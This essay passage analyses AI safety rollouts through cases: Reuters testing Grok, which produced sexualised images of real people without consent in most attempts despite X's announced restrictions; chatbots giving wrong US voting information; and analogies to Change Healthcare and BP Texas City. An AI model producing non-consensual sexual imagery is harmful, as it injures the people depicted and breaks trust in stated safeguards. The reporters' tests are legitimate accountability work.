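There is little sign that the framework misled anyone about images, because it never claimed to cover them. The company's response was more likely to mislead. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but people could still use Grok's separate app for free. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

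Reuters reporters then gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, often with a warning that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The restrictions had some effect, since Grok's public account was producing fewer such images. But a woman who read X's announcement might have thought that Grok would now refuse to make sexualised images of her.

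The reporters also tried the same or similar requests on chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta, all of which refused. These refusals are good evidence that controls already in use elsewhere would have prevented most of the harm.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, but the Commission's question is central to this case because a company can't answer it by pointing to tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

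### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

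ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that these questions are difficult because voting rules vary between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, also reports that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. A wrong deadline could keep someone from voting, but the test counted only wrong answers and did not measure whether anyone lost a vote.

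In April, Anthropic had written in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people who asked Claude.ai about registration or polling places would see a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. When NPR asked about the errors, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.

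This explanation was plausible because the banner was a feature of Claude.ai, and Anthropic had previously protected its own chatbot first. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier test, in 2024, after which Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later.

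But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. If the web safeguards had cut Claude's errors from one in three to one in 20, a 60-question test there would have produced about three wrong answers instead of 20. Even a small test should detect a difference that large. The gap in coverage may have been real, but it doesn't seem to explain the errors.

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts about elections. Those prompts measured whether it refused harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and complied with legitimate ones, so a model could pass and still give the wrong registration deadline. In another test, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms. If it searched at the same rate in October, skipped searches could explain wrong answers to at most eight of every 100 questions, so most of Claude's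 errors would have another cause. It might have found an outdated page, for example, or misread a current one.

Putting the banner on every interface might have led some voters to check these answers, but it would not have corrected them. A test that scores only the text of an answer does not measure whether a banner leads voters to check it. Replacing the answer with a link to the local election office would have prevented nearly all the errors but made the chatbot less useful.

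Anthropic's explanation would not have been very reassuring even if it had been correct, because other companies build apps on the developer interface and voters using those apps cannot tell which safeguards are switched on.

### Which gaps severity-first rollouts make more likely

At Change Healthcare, one route lacked a control. BP read a measure of one risk as a measure of another, and a reader of Anthropic's election results could easily have done the same. Grok's images were a harm outside the risks xAI's framework addressed. The cases overlap somewhat, since Reuters also found that X's new restrictions did much less in the chatbot than on the public account.

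A severity-first rollout does not strongly affect whether a route goes unprotected. Change's parent company had a rule that covered every login and still left one unprotected. Starting with a few controls might even help, because a security team with one control to install has more time to find every place it belongs. The insurance data on multi-factor login suggest that this extra time would be useful.

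BP misread its progress on frequent, minor injuries as evidence that it was controlling severe hazards. Its approach was nearly the opposite of severity-first. A refinery that addressed explosion risks first would have fitted the flare before it tracked slips. But severity-first programmes can lead to the reverse mistake of taking good results on weapons tests as evidence that hiring software is fair. Severe harms are also rare, so a company that concentrates on them has few outcomes to count and has to rely on indirect measures.

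A severity-first rollout clearly makes harm outside the chosen set more likely, because it saves time and money by leaving some harms for later. This can be a good tradeoff. If xAI's safeguards had prevented even one engineered epidemic, they would have been worth having despite the images. The tradeoff is much worse when an omitted harm is already happening, affects huge numbers of people and has a known remedy, as was the case in January 2026.

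Even a rule that requires every control in a framework can miss a harm the framework doesn't cover. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compares five frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, with ten causes of failure in government, and finds that none of the five deals specifically enough with staff who use AI tools without approval. When Britain's Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into such tools, many were already using them. The comparison is based on reading the frameworks and contains no incident data, so it can't show how much harm the omission causes.

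### Prevented harm and hindsight

These four cases are well known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common each pattern is. A company whose partial controls stopped an attack usually has nothing to report and faces no Senate hearing.

Witty did offer a figure for prevented harm, saying that UnitedHealth repelled an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. The value of the company's controls depends on how many of these attempts would otherwise have become attacks like the one on Change Healthcare. Bloomberg Government noted that the exact nature of the attempts wasn't clear. Many could have been automated probes that any password would have stopped, so the figure is nearly useless for judging how much the controls achieved.

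Hindsight, by contrast, makes a gap look more important than it was, as it may have done in the investigations of breached card merchants. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one login page without a second factor, and criminals break in through five of those pages in a year. All five investigations will find the missing factor, but nobody will investigate the other 995 companies. To learn how much the gap mattered, investigators would also need to know how often criminals broke into companies that required a second factor on every login page.

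Warnings written before the event are the best protection against this bias. UnitedHealth's policy already required the second factor, and BP's safety plan already listed a death at Texas City as a key risk, so neither organisation needed hindsight to see the danger. It is less clear that anyone should have singled out Change's portal from everything else that needed attention after the purchase.

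Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence, because they leave a record without a disaster. Between 1994 and 2004, the Texas City unit had eight serious releases from its blowdown system. The stack caught fire in two, and flammable vapour escaped without igniting in the other six. The refinery investigated only three.
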